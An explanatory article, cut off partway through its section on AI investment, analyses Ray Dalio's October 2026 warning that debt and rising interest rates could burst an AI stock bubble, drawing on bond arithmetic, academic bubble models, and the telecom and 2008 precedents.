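# Debt financing of the AI buildout and Ray Dalio's October 2026 bubble warning

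## What Dalio said in October 2026 and the argument behind it

Artificial intelligence runs in data centres, which house specialised chips and the equipment that powers and cools them. Early in the AI boom, the largest technology companies could pay to build these centres from their own profits. By 2026, several of them were spending more cash than they brought in and had begun to borrow heavily, while smaller companies had depended on loans from the start. Investors, central banks and economists now disagree over whether AI will earn enough to repay that debt, and who will bear the losses if it does not.

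On 7 October 2026, the American investor Ray Dalio called AI a "classic bubble", pointed to the debt behind it, and said that rising interest rates would soon begin to burst it. Dalio founded Bridgewater Associates in 1975 and built it into the world's largest hedge fund (a lightly regulated fund for institutions and wealthy clients that can bet on falling as well as rising prices). He gave up control of the firm in 2022 and has since sold his remaining stake, so the warning is his own and not Bridgewater's. Debt has long been his subject, and he sees the AI boom as part of what he calls the "Big Cycle", a pattern of roughly 80 years in which debt, inequality, domestic conflict and rivalry between great powers build up together (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Ray Dalio on the AI bubble nearing 1929, 2000 levels*).

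### The Singapore panel

Dalio spoke on a panel at the Forbes Global CEO Conference, at the Shangri-La Hotel in Singapore. The other panelists were Jenny Johnson, who runs the asset manager Franklin Templeton, Dilhan Pillay of the Singapore state investor Temasek, and Chartsiri Sophonpanich of Bangkok Bank. Moira Forbes moderated. Dalio's remarks reached the public through press reports that quote a few sentences each. *Ray Dalio warns AI bubble may burst amid debt and rising rates* (Tan, 2026) gives the fullest account.

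Dalio considered the boom a classic bubble for two reasons, debt and the share market's dependence on a few technology companies. Accounts of what he said about debt differ slightly. In Tan's paraphrase, investors were borrowing more and more to stay in the AI trade. According to IANS's *AI is a 'classic bubble' nearing burst* (2026), Dalio said that a large amount of debt was going into AI investment itself. He may well have meant both borrowing to buy AI shares and borrowing to build data centres, which involve different lenders. In August he had complained about unsophisticated investors buying funds that use borrowed money to magnify the market's moves. Most of the later commentary is about the data centres.

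He then said that interest rates would come under pressure to rise much further. The higher rates would do no visible harm for a time but would eventually do some damage, and he called that moment "the point at which the bubble begins to burst". The market had not reached that point, but he said, "I think we're close to that."

The warning is therefore conditional, and by Dalio's own account the condition had not yet been met. He told the audience that rising rates had not "yet had a negative effect on other things", according to AsiaOne's *Existential threats join bubble fears as AI mood sobers at Singapore forums* (2026), a Reuters story. Consistent with this, the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq 100, two leading American share indexes, reached record highs the same week, IANS noted. He also named triggers unrelated to interest rates, such as wealth taxes and a general rush to convert paper wealth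 into cash. And he separated "how terrific a technology is" from how good an investment it makes, so his warning could prove right even if AI succeeds as a technology.

Rohit Sipahimalani, Temasek's chief investment officer, saw a different danger. He told the Milken Institute Asia Summit in Singapore the same day that the biggest risk to the market was the "AI narrative", which still looked very strong to him. He could imagine it failing because of safety problems, regulation, or customers in 2027 not seeing enough return on their spending. He did not list interest rates, so if he is right, watching the bond market would give no early warning.

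### Bonds, yields and the companies that borrow

A bond is a loan that the borrower has cut into pieces which investors can buy and sell. The borrower promises a fixed yearly payment, the coupon, and returns the sum borrowed on a set date, the maturity. Bonds change hands in the meantime and their prices move, so a buyer looks at the yield, the annual return that the bond gives at its current price. For a bond with face value F, yearly coupon C and T years left to run, the price P and the yield y are tied together by

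P = C/(1+y) + C/(1+y)² + … + C/(1+y)ᵀ + F/(1+y)ᵀ

Bond prices fall as yields rise. For example, a ten-year $1,000 bond that pays $50 a year yields 5% when it sells for $1,000. If comparable new bonds start to offer 6%, nobody will pay $1,000 for the older one, and its price drops to about $926, where it also yields 6%.

The company that issued the bond still pays $50 a year when yields rise. Higher yields raise its costs when it borrows again, either to build more or to refinance (replace a maturing loan with a new one). A company that replaces $1 billion borrowed at 5% with $1 billion at 7% pays $20 million more each year for the same buildings. Floating-rate loans are an exception because their interest changes with the market during the loan. A worse problem is refinancing risk, which is the risk that lenders may offer no terms the company can afford, leaving it unable to repay the maturing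 loan.

The interest rate a company pays is the yield on a government bond of similar length plus a credit spread, the extra that lenders want mainly for the risk of default. Duprey (2026) reports in *Ray Dalio Warns Stocks Are Running Out of Room for Error* that the ten-year US Treasury bond yielded 5.22% on 8 October, up 0.42 percentage points in a month. A company with a spread of 150 basis points (1.5 percentage points) would have paid 6.72% that day. The yield and the spread can move for unrelated reasons, even in opposite directions. Government yields may rise, for example, while lenders remain happy to lend to AI companies. Dalio's remark in Singapore was about the general level of rates, which every borrower faces.

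Some borrowers need lenders much more than others. Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta, which build data centres on a vast scale and have big, profitable businesses. Neoclouds are younger companies, such as CoreWeave, that rent out AI chips and depend heavily on borrowed money. Duprey lists both kinds of company's capital spending and free cash flow (the cash that remains after capital spending) for the latest quarter. Alphabet spent $44.92 billion and had free cash flow of minus $5.86 billion, which implies that its operations covered about 87% of its capital spending. CoreWeave spent $6.42 billion and had free cash flow of minus $5.74 billion, so its operations covered only about 11%.

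The lenders include banks, bond buyers and private credit funds, which are investment funds that lend directly to companies or projects, outside banks and public bond markets. Private credit loans seldom trade, so outsiders have no market price to watch.

### What "all the supply" refers to

Dalio attributed the pressure on interest rates to "all the supply". When borrowers offer more bonds than investors want at current prices, prices fall until buyers appear, and yields rise. The reports do not record him explaining what supply he meant, so it is unclear whose bonds he had in mind.

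Four months earlier, Dalio had been talking about government debt. In a Bloomberg interview on 3 June, *AI Bubble Will Burst Eventually Says Bridgewater's Ray Dalio* (2026), he discussed the US government's deficit, with spending of about $7 trillion a year and revenue of $5 trillion. He said a deficit means that "debt has to be sold", which creates a supply and demand problem already visible in the bond market. On 8 October, the day after the Forbes panel, he told the Milken summit that the fall in bond prices was "pretty clear", with "more to go". According to Duprey's paraphrase, he attributed the fall to governments and companies competing for capital.

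Dalio therefore most likely meant the whole supply of bonds, both government and corporate, but this reading rests on an outlet's paraphrase of a different talk. He could conceivably also have meant new shares, since in August he called a surge in share issues a danger to the market. But new shares affect share prices more than interest rates, so they fit the sentence poorly.

If government deficits drive interest rates up, the AI boom could end for a reason that AI companies couldn't change by borrowing more prudently. If the AI companies' own bonds are a large part of the bond supply, the boom raises its own borrowing costs as it grows, and a slowdown would relieve some of the pressure.

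### A year of warnings

Dalio had been calling AI a bubble, or something close to one, for about a year, but his view of how soon it would burst changed over that time.

In late October 2025, Dalio saw significant "bubble elements" in the market but no imminent danger. He told CNBC in Riyadh that bubbles typically do not burst until monetary policy tightens, and he then thought easing much more likely, according to asiae.co.kr's *Ray Dalio in CNBC Interview*. In November he put the market at about 80% of the way to the extremes of 1929 and 2000, according to Bove (2026), *Ray Dalio says AI is in 'the early stages of a bubble'*. Fortune (2025) reported that month that he advised against selling merely because a bubble existed, though he expected poor returns over the following ten years. In January 2026 he described AI as being in "the early stages of a bubble", the phrase quoted in Bove's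 title.

By June, Dalio's indicators of sentiment, concentration and valuation were "close to—not at" their 1929 and 2000 levels. *Ray Dalio warns the stock market is approaching 1929 and 2000 bubble* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that he distinguished the forming of a bubble from its bursting. He also explained why sensible companies would overspend. "Nobody can get it exactly right," he said in Bloomberg's *Dalio Sees AI Bubble Bursting as Wealth Is Converted Into Money* (2026). In his account, a company either spends a fortune to capture its market without worrying whether the sum is too large, or spends too little and loses the market.

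In August, on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO*, Dalio agreed with the investor Jeremy Grantham, who had called this the biggest investment bubble in American history. Dalio saw "classic signs" of a bubble but stressed that bubbles are a matter of degree. He said two things usually end them, rising interest rates and a flood of new shares. In a September video for the World Economic Forum, he described a historical pattern in which people over-invest in a great new technology, create debt in the process, and then face a bust. Pringle (2026), in *Bulls and doomers are both right on AI, says Ray Dalio*, quoted him predicting both enormous productivity gains and "devastating effects on many people".

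Dalio had used the word "close" before Singapore, but in June he meant that the market was near the heights from which earlier bubbles fell, while in October he meant that the fall itself was near. The trigger he expected had also changed. In 2025 he was waiting for tighter monetary policy, which a central bank decides. In 2026 he spoke of long-term yields, which investors set when they buy and sell bonds, and he said in June that the authorities were trying to hold short rates down while long rates rose anyway.

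A forecast that circulates under Dalio's name, a 75% chance that the AI bubble would burst in 2026, came from a chatbot built to imitate him. Pringle (2025) questioned the chatbot in *I chatted to Ray Dalio's AI doppelgänger*. Dalio himself gave no such figure in the interviews above.

### His record on timing

Dalio's best-known mistake closely resembles his present argument. His memoir *Principles* (2017) describes how, at the start of the 1980s, he calculated that American banks had lent far more to developing countries than those countries could repay. Mexico defaulted in August 1982, as he had expected. He then predicted a depression, both to Congress and on television. But the stock market had already hit bottom that August, the Federal Reserve eased, and a long boom began. Dalio lost so much money that he had to let his staff go and borrow $4,000 from his father.

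Dalio's main forecasting success was the 2008 financial crisis. Bridgewater had warned of excessive debt beforehand, and its flagship fund ended the year with a gain while the S&P 500 lost more than a third. In January 2020, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he told investors that "cash is trash". Within weeks the pandemic sent the S&P 500 down by about a third, and investors would have done better holding cash. Few people foresaw the pandemic, so this counts against his timing more than his reasoning. Shares also recovered within months.

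Dalio's record on AI is short. His November 2025 advice not to sell held up for at least eleven months, given the record highs of October 2026. His expectation of easier policy looks less accurate with the ten-year yield above 5%, although he was referring to the central bank's stance, not long-term yields.

Dalio's October warning will be hard to judge right or wrong because he gave no date or level of interest rates, and "close" could mean a month or two years. He also often uses similar language. In February 2026 he said the world was "on the brink" of a capital war, in which states use money as a weapon, and in June he wrote on X that "we are currently on the brink" in a warning about American government debt. He came closest to giving a date for the government debt problem, as he considered the period between the November 2026 midterms and the 2028 presidential election particularly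 vulnerable. It is better to examine the mechanism he describes than to rely on his timing.

### The argument in four premises

Taken apart, the warning and what commentators have built on it come to four claims.

1. AI borrowing is large and growing. Meta's long-term debt has reached $83.66 billion, and its quarterly free cash flow fell by 91% in a year, to $784 million, by Duprey's figures. Borrowing is only part of how companies fill such gaps, however. Alphabet raised $20.3 billion in debt but $49.6 billion by selling shares, and Oracle sold $20 billion of stock. Shares have no maturity and carry no coupon, so that portion of the money is safe from refinancing risk, though it is just the sort of issuance that worried Dalio in August.

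2. Interest rates are rising and make this borrowing dearer. The rise in government yields is a matter of record. How much it costs a given company depends on how soon the company must borrow again and on its credit spread. Total interest bills are a poor guide: Oracle's rose 55% to $1.4 billion, but a bill grows when a company borrows more as well as when it borrows at a higher rate.

3. Dearer debt can end the boom. Dalio has described two routes. Borrowers may find their debts too expensive to service and cut back. Or shareholders may leave, because bonds have become the better offer. A share that costs 25 times the company's yearly profit, to take a round number, earns 4% on its price, and a buyer who could have 5.22% from the US government has to count on growth to make up the difference. Dalio said at the Milken summit that shares had withstood higher rates because there was "enough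 earnings growth", and that their advantage over bonds had narrowed. Conrad DeQuadros, head of economics at Citi Wealth, gives a reason to doubt that the boom is so fragile, in a note that Pringle quotes: profit margins were collapsing in earlier investment bubbles, whereas today they are near record highs, and American companies enter this cycle with strong balance sheets. His point covers American companies as a whole. It fits Microsoft, which had $19.6 billion left over in the quarter after all its building, much better than it fits CoreWeave.

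4. The losses would reach banks and private credit funds. For this to hold, lenders must have enough at stake in AI, and too little protection, for defaults to do them serious damage.

The first three claims are Dalio's. The fourth comes from commentators, including a columnist in the Czech outlet E15, and does not appear in reports of his remarks at the Singapore panel. It is also the easiest to separate from the others. A neocloud that failed to refinance would cost its lenders money even if the industry kept growing. Share prices can also collapse without bringing down the banks. The Nasdaq index fell 77% from its peak in 2000 to October 2002, and no American banking crisis followed.

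## What a bubble is and what debt adds to one

Economists have no agreed definition of a bubble. Most use the word for a price well above what an asset's future income can justify, but nobody knows that income in advance, least of all for a new technology. Some investors therefore look only at the price. Jeremy Grantham's firm GMO considers an asset class to be in a bubble when its inflation-adjusted price is two standard deviations above its long-term trend, which is rare. In *Valuing AI*, Grantham (2026) wrote that GMO had studied more than 300 such episodes and found only a few in which the price had moved to a lasting new level.

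Dalio also defines a bubble by its price, which he calls "unsustainably high", but he judges whether that price can last by looking at who is buying and with whose money.

### Dalio's checklist

In his 2018 book *Principles for Navigating Big Debt Crises*, Dalio listed seven signs of a bubble, which The Acquirer's Multiple's *Ray Dalio* (2024) reproduces. In paraphrase they are:

1. Prices are high by traditional yardsticks.
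2. Buyers count on prices rising fast from there.
3. Optimism is widespread.
4. Buyers use a lot of leverage, meaning borrowed money that lets them own more than their own capital would buy.
5. Buyers purchase unusually far ahead, for example by building up inventory or contracting for supplies.
6. People who were not in the market before have entered it.
7. Easy monetary policy threatens to inflate the bubble further, and tight policy to burst it.

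He also built a "bubble indicator" from the first six. Bridgewater's *Stock Market Bubble?*, which Dalio wrote in February 2021, explains that the firm scores each stock on every measure, combines the scores, and compares the result with readings for the American market back to 1910. The exact formula is proprietary, so outsiders cannot recompute the indicator. The February 2021 readings were as follows.

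| Measure | What it covers for shares | Percentile, February 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Prices against traditional measures | 82nd |
| Unsustainable conditions | Earnings growth needed for shares to beat bonds | 77th |
| New buyers | Arrival of inexperienced investors | 95th |
| Sentiment | Breadth of optimism, including new listings | 85th |
| Leverage | Borrowing and options among share buyers | Just under 80th |
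| Forward purchases | Capital spending and takeovers | Lowest of the six |
| Whole market | All six combined | 77th (100th in 1929 and 2000) |

The seventh sign, monetary policy, has no gauge, so the indicator measures how far a bubble has inflated but is little help in predicting when it will burst. Dalio called it "precarious" to time market peaks with the indicator, and had found it better at predicting which stocks would underperform others over the following three to five years. The Federal Reserve began to raise interest rates in March 2022, and the S&P 500 lost about a quarter of its value that year before it recovered. Dalio (2022) noted in *The Popping of the Bubble Stocks* that bubbles can take a year or two to unwind and usually overshoot in the other direction.

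By June 2026 Dalio put the market close to its 1929 and 2000 levels. Two of the six measures bear directly on AI. The first, forward purchases, was the weakest of the six in 2021 because the pandemic had cut investment, but the data centre boom has since reversed that fall. The second compares shares with bonds, so rising bond yields push the reading up even if share prices don't change.

The leverage measure covers people who borrow to buy shares, so it leaves out companies that borrow to build data centres. In early 2024 Dalio considered the largest technology stocks "a bit frothy" but saw no excessive leverage. By November 2025 margin debt, the money that investors borrow from their brokers, had reached a record $1.2 trillion, according to Wallstreetcn's *Dalio interprets "When will the bubble burst"* (2025). That was roughly 2% of the value of American shares. In 1929 brokers' loans came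 to nearly a tenth of the value of shares listed on the New York Stock Exchange, so the comparison with 1929 is weak on this point, although margin debt leaves out options and funds that borrow.

Even the first sign, high prices, depends on the measure used. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the economist Owen Lamont, who did not think AI was a bubble, put the CAPE ratio at 40, against 45 at the peak in 1999 and more than 90 in Japan in the late 1980s. This ratio is an index's price divided by its average inflation-adjusted earnings over the past ten years. By contrast, CEIBS's *AI Bubble*, an investor guide from the Shanghai business school, reports that in October 2026 the S&P 500 cost 19.0 times the earnings expected over the next twelve months, slightly below its recent average.

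The second figure is lower because profits have grown quickly and analysts expect more growth. But some of those profits come from the AI buildout. When a cloud company buys chips, the chipmaker books the sale at once while the buyer spreads the cost over several years, so total reported profits rise while the building continues. If lenders stopped financing it, expected earnings would fall along with share prices, and the figure of 19 would have been an underestimate.

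### Wealth, money and forced sales

Dalio's explanation of how bubbles end depends on a distinction between wealth and money. According to Tan, he described money in Singapore as a claim on goods and services, and wealth as the capacity to produce them. Teckchandani, in *Ray Dalio's warning to investors*, calls "Wealth is not money" perhaps the most important line in Dalio's interview with Bloomberg. To spend wealth, its owner must first sell it to somebody who has money.

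Dalio set out the argument at length in an essay on X in November 2025. Wealth is easy to create on paper. If a founder sells $50 million of shares at a price that values the company at $1 billion, $1 billion of wealth exists although only $50 million has changed hands. Credit lets this go further. Buyers who borrow can push up share prices without selling anything or using cash they could spend on other things, but they have to repay the loans in money.

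Dalio's main example is the American boom of 1927–1929. People borrowed to buy shares, prices rose, and the gains drew in more borrowers. Interest rates went up, partly because so many people wanted loans and partly because the Federal Reserve let rates rise. Once debt payments exceeded what the shares brought in, borrowers had to sell shares to raise cash. As Dalio wrote, "Financial wealth is of no value unless converted into money to spend" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). The sales lowered share prices and the value of the collateral (the assets pledged for loans), so lenders cut back and more borrowers had to sell.

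He rejects the more familiar explanation that investors realise profits will disappoint. He argues that it may take decades to establish whether an investment has earned enough, while a loan falls due on a fixed date. Rising rates and tighter credit are the usual causes of a rush to sell, but anything that makes many holders need cash at once would cause one.

A wealth tax is Dalio's leading example of another trigger. According to the essay, American households have about $150 trillion of wealth, less than $5 trillion of it in cash or deposits. An annual tax of 1–2% on all that wealth would require $1.5 trillion to $3 trillion in cash each year, so many people would have to sell shares or businesses to pay. At the time, California was considering a one-time 5% tax on billionaires.

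The arithmetic exaggerates the danger, and Dalio concedes that such a tax would fall only on the wealthy. The richest 0.1% of Americans held $16.15 trillion in shares and funds in the second quarter of 2026, according to Federal Reserve data that Pringle cites. A 2% tax on those holdings would raise about $323 billion a year. The government would spend that money, returning it to other people's accounts. Heavy sales could still lower share prices, since the recipients might not want to buy shares, but the economy would not run out of cash.

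Dalio's broader measure, the value of shares relative to the amount of money, has a similar problem. It stood at a 120-year high in November 2025, according to Business Today (2025). When a share is sold, the money passes from the buyer to the seller and is not used up. A high ratio means that prices could fall a long way if many holders wanted cash at the same time, but it is no guide to whether that would happen this year or in five years.

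In AI, the argument applies best to investors who have borrowed to buy shares. A data centre's owner normally repays a loan from rent or computing fees, so doesn't need to sell the building. The owner would be forced to sell only if that income fell short and nobody would refinance the loan, and by then other owners might be trying to sell similar buildings.

### How high prices can be rational

Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi, finance professors at the University of Chicago, have a different explanation for the rise and fall of technology shares, in which nobody makes a mistake. Their 2006 paper, *Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?*, starts from the fact that uncertainty about growth can raise a share's value.

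A simplified version shows why. Suppose a share will pay $1 next year, its dividend then grows at a rate g for ever, and investors want a return r of 10% a year. The share is worth

P = 1/(r − g)

If investors are sure that g is 6%, the share is worth $25. If they think 4% and 8% are equally likely, the average is still 6%, but the share is worth $16.67 at 4% and $50 at 8%, or $33.33 on average. The uncertainty raises the price by a third because 8% growth adds more value than 4% growth removes. If growth then turns out to be 4%, the price halves to $16.67. That looks like a burst bubble, even though $33.33 was a fair price given what investors knew.

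Pástor and Veronesi built a fuller model, in which a company's unusual growth eventually ends, and fitted it to the Nasdaq of March 2000. They concluded that the uncertainty needed to explain the peak was high but plausible. Nobody can observe uncertainty directly, so a critic may suspect that enough of it would justify any price. Their partial answer was that high uncertainty should also make share prices highly volatile, as Nasdaq share prices were.

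Interest rates matter in this account too. If investors in the example start to require a 12% return, the share with certain growth falls from $25 to $16.67, a loss of 33%. The share with uncertain growth falls from $33.33 to $18.75, a loss of 44%. So one can believe that AI shares are rationally priced and still expect higher rates to lower their prices more than those of the rest of the market.

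The second paper, *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (2009), tries to explain why stock prices tend to fall after a boom even when the technology succeeds. Its examples are the early American railways and the internet.

At first the whole economy uses an old technology. A new one appears in a few small companies, and nobody knows how much more productive it is. People watch those companies and revise their estimate with each surprise, becoming surer over time. If the estimate rises high enough, the entire economy switches to the new technology, which costs 10% of its capital in the standard version.

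Early on, the new companies are such a small part of the economy that their failure would hurt hardly anyone. Investors can own a little of each and ignore the risk, so the shares do not have to offer a high return. As the economy becomes likely to adopt the technology, everybody's income comes to depend on it. Investors can no longer diversify the risk away, so they pay less for shares that would do badly just when everything else did. Good news about the technology therefore raises expected profits but also makes this shared risk more likely. Toward the end, the added risk can outweigh the higher expected profits, and prices fall although the technology is doing well. Investors cannot profit from the pattern because only hindsight shows which technologies the economy adopted.

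Gutierrez and Ready (2026), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, dispute that last step. They derive an approximation for the price M of the new companies' shares:

ln M ≈ ln M₀ + [(E − t)/(T − t)] × γA²σ²

Here M₀ is what the shares would be worth if the economy converted today, t is today's date, E is the expected date of conversion and T is the date at which the model ends. γ measures investors' dislike of risk, σ² is their remaining uncertainty about the technology, and A reflects how long a gain in productivity has to build up. The second term raises the value of the shares while conversion seems far off. Good news raises M₀ but also brings E closer, which shrinks the second term. Prices can fall on good news only if E suddenly moves much closer.

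That happens in the simpler of Pástor and Veronesi's two versions, where the economy decides once, on a preset date, whether to convert. Just before that date, a little good news can change the decision from never converting to converting now. In the more realistic version, the economy converts whenever it is ready, so E falls gradually and the price keeps rising. Gutierrez and Ready ran the original code and found no bubble in the realistic version with the standard settings or 16 other combinations. They could produce one only with settings they consider implausible. Pástor and Veronesi had concluded that both versions behave alike, but for the realistic one they reported the ratio of share prices to the companies' book value, which rises and falls even when prices do not fall.

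The 2009 explanation also fits the dot-com crash poorly. It requires prices to fall while profits are still improving, but Gutierrez and Ready found that the profitability of Nasdaq's new-economy companies fell steeply as their shares collapsed. Their finding also fits poorly with Dalio's account, which plays down disappointing profits as a cause. He could reply that many internet companies sold to one another, so their profits fell because outside money had stopped coming in. The timing alone cannot show whether the fall in profits or the loss of outside money came first.

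For AI companies, prices and profitability rose together from October 2022 to December 2025, when Gutierrez and Ready's data end. The pattern has been more mixed since. Fortune (2026) reported that in the last week of July 2026, Microsoft rose 18% and Amazon 10%, while Alphabet fell 4% and Meta nearly 10%, although all four had reported strong earnings. These one-week differences look more like investors favoring companies whose spending they trust than the industry-wide decline that the 2009 model describes.

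The criticism does not refute the 2006 argument, which Pástor seems to have relied on in a lecture in Prague in October 2026. The Czech National Bank had invited him, and the lecture was almost certainly the keynote listed for 6 October, the day before Dalio spoke in Singapore, in the bank's *New Challenges in Central Banking Conference* (2026). According to e15's *AI firmy jsou ziskové. Skutečné riziko se skrývá v dluhu* ("AI companies are profitable. The real risk lies in debt"), he said that high share prices need not be a sign of madness and may be a rational response to enormous uncertainty about future productivity growth. By the column's summary, his main worry was debt.

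His own model does not address that worry. It has no lenders, and everything the companies earn goes to their shareholders. One representative investor stands in for the whole population, so nobody can owe money to anybody else or have to sell at a bad moment. The interest rate on safe loans can be set at any level, including zero, without changing the explanation. The new companies are so small that their collapse would damage nothing else. Such a model can explain why share prices rise and fall, but it cannot be used to argue that a debt-financed boom is safe.

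Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, offers a third view, that excessive optimism can be useful. In his model, an economy can settle at a low level of capital or a high one, and rational prices alone may leave it at the low one. A period of high valuations funds the investment that moves it to the high one. If optimism fades before investment passes a certain threshold, the economy slips back. If it fades after that, valuations fall but the capital stays, and workers end up with higher wages.

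In the boom Caballero describes, interest rates rise because investment competes for savings. He would consider this normal, whereas Dalio takes it as a sign that the end is approaching. Caballero's reassurance that capital can outlast a crash applies more to power lines and buildings than to AI chips, which are outdated within several years. Even when the capital survives, the people who paid for it may be ruined.

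### What changes when the buyer borrows

Suppose a data centre costs 100 and its value then falls to 60. Owners who paid for it entirely with their own money lose 40. If they put in 30 and borrowed 70, they lose their 30, and the lenders lose 10 because selling the data centre recovers only 60 of the 70 they lent. The total loss is 40 either way, but debt moves part of it to lenders, who would have earned only interest if the value had risen. In August 2026 Dalio gave an example with a steeper fall, in which an asset bought for $100 drops to $25 while the loan is still due.

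The owners take the first losses. A 10% fall in the building's value costs them 10 of their 30, or a third of their investment, and costs the lenders nothing. Lenders begin to lose money once the fall exceeds 30%, unless they have recourse, which is a right to claim the shortfall from a parent company.

Debt also has to be repaid on a schedule, and the repayment may fall due before prices recover. Suppose the building's value drops to 60 in the second year and is back at 100 after three years. Owners without debt can wait and lose nothing, but owners whose loan matures in the second year lose their whole investment, because nobody will lend them 70 against a building worth 60. Some loans require owners to act even before the loan matures. If the contract caps the debt at 75% of the building's value, these owners must put in cash or sell once the value drops below about 93.

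Uncertainty about growth also affects lenders and shareholders in opposite ways. Suppose the figures in the earlier growth example are the value of a whole company in billions of dollars, and the company owes its lenders 20. With certain growth the company is worth 25, so the lenders are safe. With uncertain growth it is worth either 16.67 or 50, an average of 33.33, but the lenders receive 16.67 in the first case and only the 20 they are owed in the second, an average of 18.33. Because uncertainty can raise a company's value while lowering the value of its loans, high share prices at AI companies are poor evidence that their debts are sound.

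How far the damage spreads depends on how the lender funded the loan. A pension fund that used its members' savings loses 10 and has less to pay out in future. A bank might have funded the same loan of 70 with 63 from depositors and 7 of its own capital. A loss of 10 would use up that capital and leave the bank 3 short of what it owes depositors, who may rush to withdraw if they suspect this. The bank would then have to cut lending to businesses unconnected to data centres.

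### The evidence on debt-financed booms

Òscar Jordà, Moritz Schularick and Alan Taylor tested whether this matters in practice in *Leveraged Bubbles* (2015). They collected data on share prices, house prices and bank lending in 17 advanced economies from 1870 onward. They defined a bubble as an inflation-adjusted price that rose more than one standard deviation above its trend and then fell by more than 15% within three years. They separated the bubbles that came with unusually fast growth in bank lending from those that did not, and tracked the economy for five years from the start of the next recession.

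Bubbles did relatively little harm unless they came with a lending boom, which raised the risk of a financial crisis and tended to be followed by deeper recessions and slower recoveries. Housing bubbles with rapid lending did the most damage. Share price bubbles were milder, but they were also worse when credit had grown quickly.

Robin Greenwood, Samuel Hanson and colleagues later estimated the risk in *Predictable Financial Crises* (2022), using data from 42 countries since 1950. They looked for periods when business debt had grown unusually fast over three years (in the top fifth of their sample) and share prices had also risen strongly (in the top third), and for similar periods in household debt and house prices. A financial crisis began within the next three years in about 40% of such cases, compared with about 7% in normal times.

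Both studies support Dalio's view that debt is what makes a bubble dangerous, but neither applies directly to AI. Jordà and colleagues count a boom as a bubble only after prices have fallen, so the 2026 boom could not yet qualify. They also measure bank lending across a whole economy, whereas AI companies raise much of their money by selling bonds or borrowing from private credit funds. Greenwood and colleagues use a broader measure of debt, which fits AI better. But their 40% applies to a country whose businesses as a whole are borrowing heavily, and one industry can borrow recklessly without raising the national total much. Even in their danger zone, most booms did not lead to a crisis within three years.

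### Telecoms and dot-coms, 1996–2002

The closest precedent for the AI buildout is the telecom boom, which ran alongside the dot-com boom. Telecom companies relied far more on debt to build their networks. Dot-com companies raised money mainly by selling shares, so shareholders bore most of the loss when the companies failed.

In 1996 a new American law opened local telephone markets to competition. Industry executives claimed that internet traffic was doubling every hundred days, when it was doubling about once a year. Over the next five years telecom companies invested more than $500 billion, most of it borrowed, in fibre-optic cable, switches and wireless networks. Equipment makers lent money to their own customers, and by 2000 Lucent alone had promised its customers about $8 billion. Meanwhile, better equipment let each fibre carry far more data, which left much of the new cable unused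 and caused prices to collapse.

*The Economist* estimated that the telecom industry's debts worldwide had reached about $1 trillion by mid-2002. Global Crossing, which had laid cables under the oceans, went bankrupt in January of that year with $12.4 billion of debt. WorldCom followed in July with about $41 billion, after admitting to accounting fraud. It was the largest American bankruptcy up to that time. Its shareholders lost everything, and holders of its main bonds recovered about 36 cents on the dollar. The rating agency Moody's counted about $160 billion of corporate bond defaults in 2002, then a record, and telecom companies accounted for the largest share.

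The banks came through well. Insured American banks and savings institutions earned a record $105 billion in 2002, and only 11 of them failed. Much of the telecom debt was in bonds, whose owners included insurers, pension funds and mutual funds that had not borrowed heavily to buy them. The Federal Reserve also helped by cutting its interest rate from 6.5% to 1.75% during 2001. It might have less room to help this way again if, as Dalio argues, investors keep long-term yields high regardless of what the authorities do with short-term yields.

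As in the telecom boom, AI companies are building ahead of demand they cannot measure, some of them depend on lenders, and suppliers finance some of their customers. Better chips or software could also leave older data centres underused, as better equipment did with fibre. The neoclouds are the nearest equivalent to the new telecom companies of the 1990s.

The comparison is much weaker for the hyperscalers. If their AI projects failed, they could repay a good deal of debt with income from advertising, software and cloud services, which Global Crossing could not have done. However, unused fibre kept its value better than AI chips are likely to. Whoever bought fibre cheaply in 2003 could still use it a decade later, while a lender that seizes a data centre in 2028 may find that few customers want the chips inside.

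### The comparison with 2008

The financial crisis of 2008 is the usual example of what happens when lenders have borrowed too much. American house prices fell by more than a quarter and the economy shrank by about 4%, whereas it had hardly shrunk in the 2001 recession. Subprime mortgages, the riskiest kind, made up only about $1.3 trillion of more than $10 trillion in American home loans, but banks had packaged many of them into securities and kept or insured a large share. Investment banks such as Lehman Brothers held about $30 of assets for every dollar of their own capital, and had paid for much of this with loans they had to renew every few days. A fall of little more than 3% in the value of those assets was enough to ruin the banks.

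AI debt is small by comparison, even on Morgan Stanley's forecast of more than $500 billion of new borrowing in 2026. The borrowers are also companies rather than households. After 2007, families who owed more than their homes were worth cut their spending, which spread the slump to businesses across the economy. An AI bust would hit construction firms and equipment makers first.

But small size offers limited reassurance, because $1.3 trillion of subprime loans was also small next to the financial system that they brought down. People underestimated the danger partly because they did not know which institutions held the losses. Losses on private credit loans, which have no market price, are also hard to locate, though the funds that make these loans generally borrow far less against their capital than Lehman did.

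## How much is being borrowed for AI, and by whom

Press reports on AI debt often mix up three quantities: what companies invest in a year, what debt they issue in a year, and what they owe in total. Suppose a company spends $100 million on a data centre, covering $60 million from profits and $40 million from a $50 million bond sale. It uses the other $10 million to repay an old bond. Its investment is $100 million and its debt issuance is $50 million, but its outstanding debt has risen by only $40 million.

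### Investment

In June 2026, Morgan Stanley expected Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta to spend a combined $700 billion on capital projects that year, and hyperscalers to spend more than $1 trillion in 2027, according to Austin Globe's *Morgan Stanley sees AI debt issuance more than doubling*. PIMCO (2026), a large bond investor, reported a lower analyst consensus for 2027 of $870 billion for the five largest hyperscalers, up from nearly $690 billion for 2026.

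Such forecasts have tended to be too low. PIMCO noted that the consensus had stood at roughly $480 billion at the start of the year. Ryan Hammond of Goldman Sachs, quoted in the Danish newsletter Økonomisk Ugebrev, considered a later consensus of $920 billion for 2027 too conservative because it implied that growth would slow from 84% in 2026 to 22%.

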